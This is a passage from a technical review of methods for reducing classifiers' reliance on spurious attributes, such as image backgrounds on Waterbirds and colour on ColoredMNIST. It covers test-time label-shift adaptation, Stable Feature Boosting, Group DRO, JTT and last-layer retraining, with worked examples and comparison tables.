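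Their own method, DAT, neither projects nor translates. It asks whether an image that matches a phrase also resembles real images from that group. For each group, such as landbirds on water, DAT keeps a small set of reference images from the training or validation data. It compares the test image with both the group's text description and its reference images, then calculates

corrected similarity = similarity / (D + ε)^λ,

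where D is larger when the image lies in a sparse region relative to the group's reference images, λ sets the strength of the correction and ε is a small constant. Suppose a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.30 to "landbird on land" but a D of 1.5, and a similarity of 0.26 to "waterbird on land" with a D of 1. With λ = 1 and ε close to zero, the corrected similarities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the correct group wins.

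Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistent gains in worst-group and average accuracy across benchmarks. DAT needs no attribute labels for the test images, but it needs reference images sorted by group. The variant DAT* uses text prompts to predict each reference image's background. It still needs a list of the possible backgrounds and, according to the paper's formulas, class labels for the reference images.

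*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the 512-dimensional embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts, uses text descriptions to identify those that represent the background, and rebuilds the embeddings without them. The paper reports a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *PRISM* (2025) uses guidance from a language model to learn a projection, with a loss designed to separate spurious from useful content. *SAGE* (2025) leaves the embeddings unchanged and chooses prompts by how well they separate the classes, so the user does not have to name an attribute.

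### Switching off parts of the network

Accuracies for all four groups can show whether a model now relies less on the background or merely predicts "waterbird" more often. These accuracies are available for a related approach that removes the contribution of entire components of the network.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) introduced a version of this approach for CLIP's attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of an image. The researchers described each head's role in words, manually selected the heads that respond to location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. This requires knowing that location is the spurious attribute. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also corrects biased attention heads.

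*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extended component removal to other image networks and gives the Waterbirds accuracy of every group before and after:

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
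| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

Accuracy improved for both conflicting groups in all six models, and for neither aligned group in any of them. A general shift towards one class would have raised accuracy for one conflicting group and lowered it for the other, so these models came to rely less on the background. In CLIP, the accuracy gap between backgrounds fell from 41 points to 7 for waterbirds and from 41 to 11 for landbirds. The conflicting groups gained more than twice as much as the aligned groups lost.

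Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each group is in deployment. Weighted by the group sizes in the balanced Waterbirds test set, CLIP's average accuracy rises from about 73% to 80%. Weighted by those in the training set, where 95% of the birds are on their usual background, it falls from about 92% to 84%.

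## Experiments that vary how strongly the attribute goes with the label

Removing components from CLIP raised its average accuracy on balanced Waterbirds images but would lower it on images as skewed as the training set. Testing a method at a single correlation can therefore be misleading. Some researchers instead train a model at one correlation and test it across the whole range, from data where the attribute always agrees with the label to data where it always conflicts.

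A model that relies on the attribute becomes less accurate as the correlation in the test data moves away from the one in training, while a model that does not use the attribute scores about the same on every test set. An adapted model can beat both if it adjusts to how the attribute goes with the label in each test set, for example by reversing its colour rule on ColoredMNIST.

Such a model re-uses the attribute instead of ignoring it. When the attribute is unrelated to the label at test time, as in Waterbirds, the same predictions serve both average accuracy and even accuracy across the groups. Otherwise, re-using the attribute favours average accuracy, while ignoring it favours even accuracy.

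### Reweighting the model's outputs

Sun and colleagues call their method test-time label-shift adaptation. Their source model predicts the label y and the attribute z together, so on ColoredMNIST it has four outputs, one for each group (a combination of class and colour). They assume that the images in each group look the same in the source (training) data and the target (test) data, and that only the groups' shares change. The definition of a correlation shift makes the same assumption about the images but also holds the share of each class fixed, which Sun and colleagues do not require.

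With p_s for source probabilities and p_t for target probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

p_s(y, z | x) ∝ p(x | y, z) × p_s(y, z)

p_t(y, z | x) ∝ p(x | y, z) × p_t(y, z).

The term p(x | y, z), which describes what images of each group look like, would be hard to model. But it is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other removes it:

p_t(y, z | x) ∝ p_s(y, z | x) × p_t(y, z) / p_s(y, z).

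The method therefore multiplies each output by the group's target share divided by its source share, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then adds the results for the two colours to get the probability of each class.

Suppose each aligned group makes up 0.475 of the source data and each conflicting group 0.025. The model detects an image's colour clearly and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the label that usually went with that colour and 0.2 to the other. If the target groups are balanced, the new weights are 0.8 × 0.25/0.475 = 0.42 and 0.2 × 0.25/0.025 = 2, so the conflicting label has a probability of 0.83.

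| Target shares | Each aligned group | Each conflicting group | Aligned label | Conflicting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Reversed | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The shape in this image favours the conflicting label by 4.75 to 1. But in the source data, the aligned label is 19 times as common as the conflicting label for this colour, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 for the aligned label. Reweighting replaces the 19 to 1 ratio with the ratio in the target data.

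### Estimating the new shares

The target shares are unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate them by expectation-maximisation (EM). The procedure starts from the source shares and repeats two steps:

1. Use the current shares to calculate each test image's probability of belonging to each group.
2. Set each group's share to the average of its probabilities over all the test images.

Suppose that shape points to the right label in 83% of images, the same 4.75 to 1 odds as before, and that the target data are balanced. The estimated share of conflicting images starts at 5% and rises to 11%, 19%, 29% and 37% in the first four rounds, then approaches the true value of 50%. The likelihood that EM maximises has a single peak if the images contain enough information to tell the groups apart. When there are many groups, Sun and colleagues can also add a small fixed count to each one to stabilise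 the estimates.

Generative multi-task learning, an earlier method that makes the same assumption about the groups, raises the source shares to the power 1 − α instead of estimating shares. The user has to choose α.

The reweighting formula can also stop the model from using the correlation between attribute and label, if we enter balanced shares regardless of the test data. According to Sun and colleagues, this works best when some summary of the image holds all the image's information about the label and the attribute does not affect that summary. The best predictor for balanced data then has the same expected loss for both values of the attribute within a class. The condition fails for very simple inputs, such as a single bit that is 1 if either the label or the attribute is 1. Whenever the attribute is 1, that bit contains no information about the label.

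### The sweep on coloured digits and chest X-rays

In the example with 83% reliable shapes, the accuracies would be:

| Target data | Unadapted | Shape only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% aligned (same as source) | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| 50% aligned | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% aligned (reversed) | 5% | 83% | 95% |

The adapted model does best at the two extremes, where colour best predicts the label. But on the reversed data, it classifies every image by colour and misclassifies all the aligned ones.

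The ColoredMNIST experiment by Sun and colleagues has the same pattern. They mixed two extreme distributions, one fully aligned and one fully conflicting, and trained a small convolutional network with the mixing parameter at 0.05, which gives the source shares of 0.475 and 0.025 used above. They then tested the network at 21 values of the parameter from 0 to 1. For each test, they estimated the shares from an unlabelled set of 64 or 512 images and classified the same images.

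The area under the ROC curve fell steadily for the unadapted model as the target moved away from the source, but stayed roughly constant for two models trained to ignore colour. For the adapted model, it followed a U shape. It matched the better of the two colour-ignoring models at 0.5, where colour carries no information about the label, and exceeded it elsewhere. The adapted model came closer to an "oracle" version that used the true shares with 512 images than with 64.

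The method needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so it also works without a neural network. Sun and colleagues found similar results on ColoredMNIST with gradient-boosted decision trees.

The researchers repeated the sweep on CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the attribute was the patient's sex. A pretrained network turned each X-ray into a list of 1,376 numbers, and a linear model classified them. Sex was easier to predict from these numbers (area under the curve 0.973) than the disease was (0.861), so a model could easily use it as a shortcut. The adapted model again did better than the models that ignored the attribute, and all of these did better than the unadapted model. The ranking was similar when the researchers trained a ResNet-50 directly on the images, although all the methods scored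 lower.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using an attribute such as sex may be problematic or forbidden in some settings, even if it improves accuracy.

### When the estimated shares are wrong

In the example with 83% reliable shapes and a balanced target set, any estimate of the aligned share between 17% and 83% gives the same predictions as the true value of 50%, so the estimate can be far off without doing damage. At an estimate of 90%, the model gives the conflicting image from the worked example a probability of only 0.35 for its true label and still misclassifies it. At an estimate of 5%, the model makes the opposite mistake and relies on a reversed colour rule that doesn't hold.

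Overconfidence can cause errors of this size. Suppose the network gives the aligned label a probability of 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.80. Dividing out the 19 to 1 source odds then suggests that the shape favours the aligned label by about 5 to 1, when it actually favours the other label. If the network makes the same mistake on similar images, EM will reduce the estimated share of conflicting images towards zero, even if half the images conflict.

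To prevent this, Sun and colleagues first train the network with an adjustment for the source shares, which discourages it from learning the shortcut. They then calibrate its outputs on labelled source data by dividing the logits by a fitted constant and adding a fitted offset for each group. When they left out calibration on CheXpert, all the methods did worse and varied more between runs, and a large gap opened between the adapted model and the oracle version. Both versions used the same uncalibrated network, so the gap must come from poorly estimated shares.

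Researchers continue to work on the estimation step. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces LEIP, which consistently outperformed EM at estimating class shares on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Correcting a spurious correlation, however, requires the share of each combination of class and attribute, and some of these shares are very small. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, extends EM to a type of shift in which the distributions of inputs and labels both change. This might help relax the assumption that each group looks the same at test time, but the result is theoretical.

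*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) applies a related idea to photographs that contain several kinds of object. Its method estimates at test time how often one label occurs when another is present, without changing the network. The estimates were similar for datasets with similar labels and differed between datasets with less similar labels, which supports re-estimating such associations for each dataset.

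### Effects on the minority groups

The sweeps measure performance over all test images, but Sun and colleagues also report accuracy for each Waterbirds group. In the table below, "equal shares" means the model treats the groups as equal in size, and "estimated shares" means full adaptation with EM. Sun and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Group | Ordinary training | Equal shares | Estimated shares |
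|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.95 | 94.43 | 94.59 |
| Landbirds on water | 86.57 | 88.38 | 93.68 |
| Waterbirds on land | 86.02 | 91.32 | 95.72 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.76 | 93.15 | 97.12 |

With estimated shares, the model is 7 and 10 points more accurate on the two minority groups than after ordinary training. The gap between backgrounds falls from 12.4 points to 0.9 for landbirds and from 9.7 to 1.4 for waterbirds, so the model depends much less on the background.

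Reweighting alone probably did not produce the whole improvement. If a model assigns a probability near 1 to a water background, changing the shares only moves the threshold between "landbird" and "waterbird" for images on water, so if one group's accuracy rises, the other's should fall or stay the same. But both groups on water are 4 to 5 points more accurate with estimated shares than with equal shares. The two columns may therefore come from different networks, since the researchers selected a model for each method separately.

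The paper's main results table can also mislead because its Waterbirds figures come from two different models. The worst-group accuracy of 88.38% is from the equal-shares model, while the average accuracy of 95.23% is from an adapted model chosen by average accuracy. That adapted model scored 87.66% on waterbirds on land, compared with 80.61% for an ordinary model chosen in the same way.

Sun and colleagues tested three other datasets, including CelebA and MultiNLI, and adaptation lowered the lowest group accuracy on them relative to equal shares. In CelebA, the task was to classify hair colour, and the attribute was sex. In MultiNLI, the task was to classify how two sentences are logically related, and the attribute was negation words.

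| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal shares | Estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.02 | 88.38 | 93.68 |
| CelebA | 80.83 | 84.72 | 51.25 |
| MultiNLI | 68.60 | 76.33 | 63.76 |
| CivilComments | 68.32 | 79.27 | 74.94 |

We would expect the CelebA result from a method that tracks the correlation. The groups' shares are similar in the training and test data, and blond men are rare in both. An accurate estimate of the test shares therefore reintroduces the training correlation, and the model predicts "blond" less often. Accuracy rose for both groups with darker hair but fell from 95.88% to 80.70% for blond women and from 84.72% to 51.25% for blond men. Waterbirds is more favourable to the method because its test backgrounds are balanced.

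### The need for attribute labels

The source model can predict the attribute only if its training data include attribute labels. Sun and colleagues tested how many labels are needed by hiding some of them. They trained a separate model on the remaining labels and used its predicted probabilities to fill in the missing ones. When they hid 93.75% of the labels on Waterbirds, leaving about 300 images with a known background, worst-group accuracy was 91.28%, compared with 88.38% when all the labels were available.

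The researchers' conclusion that accuracy barely drops as more labels go missing holds for Waterbirds, but at the same level of missing labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.72% to 77.22% on CelebA and from 79.27% to 66.64% on CivilComments. These worst-group figures start from the equal-shares scores, so they seem to test the source model and not the estimation of target shares. The researchers chose settings using a validation set that always had complete labels.

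### Relearning colour from shape

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which re-uses the attribute without attribute labels but requires several training environments, such as the two in ColoredMNIST. A feature is stable if it predicts the label in the same way in every environment, as shape does, and unstable if its relationship with the label changes, as colour's does. SFB learns a predictor from the stable features and uses its predictions on the test images as pseudo-labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in the test data.

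In most self-training, the spurious attribute can influence the pseudo-labels. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes the pseudo-labelling methods STAR and ATDOC vulnerable on spurious-correlation benchmarks, because wrong pseudo-labels spread errors through training. If SFB's pseudo-labels come from shape alone, their errors should be unrelated to colour.

The theory assumes that the stable features keep the same relationship with the label at test time and are at least somewhat informative about it. It also assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent among images with the same label, which Eastwood and colleagues call complementarity. The method needs a calibrated stable predictor as well.

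ColoredMNIST meets these assumptions. Shape agrees with the noisy label 75% of the time, so a calibrated shape predictor gives class 1 a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25. SFB's correction treats the pseudo-label Ŷ as a random draw from these probabilities. Such a draw would match the noisy label with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. SFB can estimate this figure from the predictor's probabilities, without test labels.

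Take the colour that went with class 1 in training. In the reversed test data, only 10% of the images with this colour belong to class 1. The pseudo-labels are so noisy, however, that 40% of them are class 1. SFB corrects this with the formula

P(Y = 1 | colour) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | colour) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes. Here it gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true value.

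A model trained on a weak predictor's pseudo-labels can therefore learn a relationship to the label that is stronger than the predictor's own, provided that ε₀ + ε₁ is greater than 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever the stable features are informative. They put the statistical efficiency of the pseudo-labels, relative to true labels, at ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, or 0.25 in this example, so weaker pseudo-labels require more test images.

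SFB then combines the two predictions by adding their logits and subtracting the logit of the overall share of class 1. Suppose the two classes are equally common, so the subtracted logit is zero, and the shape gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 while the colour gives it 0.10. The odds are 3 to 1 in favour from the shape and 9 to 1 against from the colour, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 against, and the model predicts the class that the colour favours.

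### Results across the range of correlations

In the usual ColoredMNIST test setting, where colour agrees with the label in 10% of images, SFB raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%. A network trained on grey images reached 72.1%, and one trained on labelled test data reached 89.9%.

Eastwood and colleagues also varied the share of test images whose colour agrees with the label. The "self-training" rows give results for updating every layer on the model's own pseudo-labels. The invariant model uses a penalty from *Invariant Risk Minimization* to discourage reliance on colour.

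| Method | 100% agree | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 97.5 | 88.5 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 25.1 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary model with self-training | 100.0 | 90.0 | 80.2 | 50.1 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Invariant model | 70.6 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Invariant model with self-training | 99.6 | 89.4 | 79.5 | 63.5 | 76.4 | 87.2 | 98.2 |
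| SFB | 100.0 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 79.3 | 88.7 | 98.9 |

The second row is some of the clearest evidence that self-training can strengthen a shortcut. After self-training, the ordinary model's accuracy at every point in the range almost exactly equals the share of images whose colour agrees with the label. The model now classifies by colour alone, as the theory of entropy minimisation predicts for a model that already favours colour.

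Given the same kind of self-training, the invariant model instead learned to use colour in whichever direction held in the test data. At 10% agreement, its accuracy came within 1.5 points of SFB's. Much of SFB's gain at the extremes therefore seems to come from starting with a model that ignores colour. SFB's main advantage over this simpler method is in the middle of the range, where colour is uninformative. There, self-training lowered the invariant model's accuracy from 69.9% to 63.5%, while SFB stayed at 69.2%.

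In a separate test at 10% agreement, a basic version of SFB reached 78.0%. Adding the bias correction raised this to 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable predictor raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels raised it to 88.1% after three rounds and 88.7% after five. These are averages of only three runs, with standard errors of up to 2.9 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Repeating rounds on batches of 2,048 images also gives SFB more opportunity to learn than methods that process each batch once.

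Eastwood and colleagues did not test SFB on Waterbirds, which has a single training set and no separate environments from which to learn which features are stable. On PACS, where the test images are in a style absent from training, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy by 2 to 3 points for each of the four styles. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, the gain was 0.5 points, and the adapted model was no better than ordinary training (90.3% and 90.2%). The researchers say SFB can help only where a stable predictor already generalises better than an ordinary one, which was not the case on Camelyon17.

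SFB also improved from 74.9% to 88.6% on synthetic data that violate complementarity. The researchers suggest that the violation may be weak in the test data, or that the method needs only a weaker assumption.

### Accuracy above the 75% ceiling

On the noisy version of ColoredMNIST, SFB exceeds the 75% accuracy limit for shape alone because colour depends on the label after noise has flipped some of the labels. In the reversed test data, reversing the colour rule from training gives the right label 90% of the time, so the best classifier for these data uses only colour.

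The ColoredMNIST results give only overall accuracy, but we can estimate group accuracies by assuming the model reads every shape correctly. Suppose that when shape and the reversed colour rule disagree, the model follows colour a fraction q of the time. Its accuracy is then 75 + 25q percent on conflicting examples and 75 × (1 − q) percent on aligned ones. Conflicting examples make up 90% of the test set, so overall accuracy is 75 + 15q percent. An accuracy of 88.1% therefore corresponds to q ≈ 0.87, a sign of heavy reliance on colour.

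An average accuracy of 88.1% requires q to be about 0.87, which implies an accuracy of about 97% on conflicting examples and just under 10% on aligned ones. Before adaptation, a model that ignored colour would have scored about 70% on both groups. By this estimate, SFB raised average accuracy by 17.5 points and lowered worst-group accuracy by about 60 points.

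## Comparisons with methods that retrain or use group labels

SFB raised average accuracy on the reversed colours but lowered it on the aligned digits. Other methods target the worst group directly, using labels that a test-time method lacks. Their scores indicate roughly how much minority-group accuracy is attainable on Waterbirds.

### Three ways to use labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, needs a group label for every training image. It keeps a weight for each group, and at each step it multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's current loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and trains on the weighted loss. Suppose the four groups start at 0.25 each, and waterbirds on land have a loss of 1.2 while the others have 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. With η = 1, one update raises the weight of waterbirds on land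 to 0.49, whereas in ordinary training they make up 1.2% of the images.

Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) does not use group labels in training. It trains an ordinary model, collects the training images that model misclassifies, and trains a second model that counts each of those images λ times. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the first model's errors identify the rare images in Waterbirds, using a CLIP network. The misclassified images included 78.6% of the worst group, which matches 44 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and this group made up 24.1% of the misclassified images. With λ = 20, those 44 images would count as much as 880 ordinary images, close to the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

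JTT finds mistakes by comparing predictions with true labels, whereas DeYO has to use shuffled patches instead. JTT also needs group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. Without them, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6%, according to figures collected in *SAGE*, a September 2026 paper on generated training images. This paper is unrelated to the prompt-selection method of the same name.

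*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR freezes all but the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, then fits a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The background carries no information about the label in such a set, so the two-feature bird classifier's new background weight is zero.

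### Scores on Waterbirds

*SAGE* reports worst-group accuracies of 89.9% for Group DRO, 86.7% for JTT and 92.9% for DFR, all copied from earlier publications. Other 2026 papers give the same figure for JTT but different ones for Group DRO and DFR. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) both report 91.4% for Group DRO, and *HSFM* reports 92.3% for DFR.

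Implementation can change a method's results by much more than these small disagreements. *SAGE* reports its own run of DFR, which reached 89.7% on Waterbirds but only 62.8% on CelebA, where the copied figure is 88.3%. That run omitted the repeated subsampling and the ℓ1 penalty on the weights, both of which are part of the standard procedure. Differences of a point or two between the best methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

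HSFM and ProME have the highest recent scores in these comparisons, both with 93.1% worst-group accuracy. HSFM leaves the network below the last layer unchanged. It selects the 64 validation images per class with the highest loss, then edits the stored representations of 32 training images so that a last layer trained on them does better on those validation images. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 93.1%. HSFM uses group labels only to choose settings, but it benefits from the balanced validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

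ProME splits the training images in half according to how clearly each one resembles its own class and not the other. It penalises differences in the network's performance between the two halves, then fits a DFR-style last layer to every saved version of the network and keeps the best version. Both the fitting and the selection use group-labelled validation images.

Among the listed methods that use no group labels at any stage, SAGE scores highest, at 89.5%. It clusters the training images by their CLIP embeddings, fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters, and generates extra images for the rare ones. The generator also produces a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Group labels therefore seem to add three or four points on this dataset, though methods without them may do worse where the rare combinations do not form clear clusters.

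### What the last layer contributes

DFR can work only if the frozen network already represents the bird's shape in a usable form. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9 | 94.7 |
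| 95% aligned, as in Waterbirds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% aligned | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Without the backgrounds, even the network that had never seen a conflicting image recognised the birds almost as well as the others. The network in the last row had no background correlation to learn from, but it also lost 20 points on ordinary scenes, probably because they were new to it. So not every error that a background causes is a sign of a learned shortcut, and the errors may overstate the shortcut's size.

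These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied much of their knowledge of birds. But the researchers also found usable core features without pretraining, in images that pair an easy digit with a harder picture. Shape also remained readable from networks trained on coloured digits, even some with zero worst-group accuracy. The clearest exception was a task with cars and trucks where the easy digit always agreed with the label.

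Kirichenko and colleagues also report that a network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This is good evidence that the two-feature classifier describes the failure correctly, with the network having both features but its last layer giving the background too much weight.

Two ablations from 2026 suggest that much of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from retraining the last layer. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of ProME's first stage, whose worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before last-layer retraining and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it. In the *SAGE* experiments, training on the extra images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, whereas retraining only the last layer of the original network on generated images raised it to between 84.1% and 88.6%, depending on the number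 of images.

However, the result depends on the data used to fit the new last layer. Wang and colleagues kept ProME's network fixed and got 92.5% when they fitted the last layer to balanced validation images, but 73.8% when they used balanced training images. The balanced training set has only 56 images per group, and the network had already been fitted to them. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was under two points.

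### Could normalisation parameters do the same?

Tent and DeYO leave the last layer alone and change only the scale γ and shift β of each normalised channel. In a simplified network whose last layer follows directly after normalisation, a two-class logit is

a = Σ w × (γz + β) + b,

summed over the channels, where z is the normalised value, w the last-layer weight and b a constant. Only the product wγ determines how much a channel counts. Halving γ for a channel that detects water has the same effect as halving its weight in the last layer, so these methods could in principle imitate DFR without touching that layer.

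Adjusting γ can do less in a real ResNet, because after the last normalisation layer the network adds a signal from an earlier layer that bypasses that γ, then sets negative values to zero. Still, DeYO's rise in accuracy from about 20% to 67% on ColoredMNIST suggests that changing normalisation parameters can make a network rely much more on shape.

The lack of information seems to be the greater obstacle. DFR learns from the true classes of several hundred balanced images, while an entropy step uses only the model's own predictions. DeYO's filter makes up for some of the missing information, but DeYO also takes few steps and changes the normalisation statistics, and both could limit its accuracy. Training γ and β with true labels on balanced images would separate these explanations. If worst-group accuracy then came close to DFR's, that would rule out the choice of parameters as the limit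 on the test-time methods.

### Treating one group as the target

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues turned Waterbirds into a domain adaptation problem. Their source data are the 4,739 labelled training images from three of the four groups. The target is the fourth group, waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled images for training and 642 for testing. Every source image with a land background therefore shows a landbird, which makes the correlation stricter than in the usual dataset.

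The method has four stages:

1. Train a network on all the source data and keep its representations.
2. Draw ten random samples, each a fifth the size of the source data, and fit a linear classifier to each.
3. Give every target image a soft pseudo-label, a weighted average of the ten classifiers' probabilities.
4. Train a final classifier on these pseudo-labels against an adversary, which may shift the weights and move each representation a limited distance to make the loss as large as possible.

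The ten samples should differ, so that some rely less on the background. On Waterbirds their mix of groups cannot differ much, because the source data contain 184 landbirds on water and a sample of 948 images would have about 37, give or take six. The adversary's changes to the representations may therefore matter more here than the mixing.

| Method | Waterbirds target | ColoredMNIST target |
|---|---|---|
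| Ordinary training on source data | 48.4 | 0.9 |
| DANN, which aligns source and target features | 35.8 | 0.9 |
| MCD, the best existing adaptation method on Waterbirds | 59.0 | 1.9 |
| New method | 87.3 | 7.5 |
| New method, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO with labelled target images | 90.6 | 73.1 |

The Waterbirds gain is large, but the scores cover only the target group, which consists entirely of waterbirds. A classifier that always predicted "waterbird" would score 100%. Without accuracies for the landbirds, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from better use of shape rather than from predicting "waterbird" more often. Tuning with labelled target images adds to the problem because those images are also all waterbirds. The ColoredMNIST target also has a single class, and the method hardly improved accuracy there.

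The set-up gives the method three advantages over test-time adaptation. It can use the labelled source images throughout, it can train on the target images repeatedly, and its unlabelled data come entirely from one minority group, whereas Tent and DeYO receive mixed batches from all four groups. Assembling that target set required knowing both the bird and the background in each image.

### Labels, data and accuracy

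The table brings together the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. Where publications disagree, it gives both figures.

| Method | Labels needed | Source data needed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Classes | Full training set | 73.2 to 74.9 |
| Group DRO | Classes; groups in training and validation | Full training set | 89.9 or 91.4 |
| JTT | Classes; groups in validation, for selection | Full training set, used twice | 86.7 |
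| DFR | Classes; groups in validation, for fitting | Balanced held-out images | 92.3 or 92.9 |
| HSFM | Classes; groups in validation, for selection | 32 training images and the validation set | 93.1 |
| ProME | Classes; groups in validation, for fitting and selection | Full training set and the validation set | 93.1 |
| SAGE | Classes | Full training set | 89.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Source classes; a few target labels for tuning | 4,739 images | 87.3, target group only |
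| Tent | None | None | 54.1 |
| DeYO | None | None | 73.9 |
| DualTTA | None | None | 72.5 |

DFR, HSFM and the test-time methods need an already trained network in addition to the last two requirements. The labels used to train that network are not counted for Tent, DeYO and DualTTA.

The gap of almost 20 points between DeYO and the best retraining methods is only a rough guide, because the source models in the DeYO and DualTTA experiments started at 64.9% and 62.9%, about ten points below the ordinary models in the retraining papers. DeYO removed about a quarter of worst-group errors, and HSFM removed nearly three-quarters. Comparing these shares accounts for the different starting scores but not for differences in the networks' features, so it is also rough.

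Zhu and colleagues show how much the network matters by running the same methods on two CLIP models. Their own method, PPA, trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. It first removes the directions that correspond to the class names, so a classifier trained on what is left has to rely on the background. PPA then uses that classifier's mistakes as substitute group labels to train the final classifier. It uses real group labels only in the validation set, to choose settings.

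| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | 54.2 | 26.5 |
| Orth-Cali | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 75.1 | 90.8 |
| DFR | 73.2 | 89.7 |
| PPA | 84.3 | 87.2 |

DFR's score varies by more than 16 points depending on the network, almost as much as the gap between DeYO and DFR in the previous table. Orth-Cali, which only removes background directions taken from text, scored slightly higher than DFR on the smaller model but 21 points lower on the larger one. Retraining seems to help most when the representation contains enough information for a new last layer to use.

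### Adapting a model that is already robust

One could retrain a model with DFR or Group DRO and then adapt it at test time. The 2026 retraining papers evaluate their models without this step, so their results don't show whether test-time adaptation would raise or lower minority-group accuracy.

The two-feature classifier suggests that the answer depends on the test data. With weights of 2 on shape and 0 on background, every prediction depends only on shape, and C is about 0.21 for every image. If half the test images conflict, the steps on the background weight cancel out and it stays at zero. If only 5% conflict, as in the Waterbirds training set, the average step raises the background weight by 0.19 and the shape weight by 0.21, so entropy minimisation would make a robust model rely on the background again.

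The closest experiments, both described earlier, had mixed results. Before self-training, the invariant model of Eastwood and colleagues was about equally accurate on aligned and conflicting digits. When the test data held an even mixture of the two, self-training lowered the model's average accuracy, so accuracy on at least one kind of digit must have fallen by about six points. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, replacing equal group shares with estimated ones raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (possibly with a different network) but lowered it sharply on CelebA.

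Replacing the normalisation statistics poses a further risk for a DFR model. DFR fits the last layer to representations computed with the training statistics, and its weights may no longer cancel the background once every channel has been rescaled.

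## Audits of tuning, batches, reruns and sampling error

Most of the scores so far come from each method's own designers, who also chose its settings and source model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead compared existing methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their benchmark, TTAB, gives every method the same source models and optimiser, and includes both ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. To their knowledge, they were the first to test the main adaptation methods on spurious correlations.

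### The TTAB benchmark

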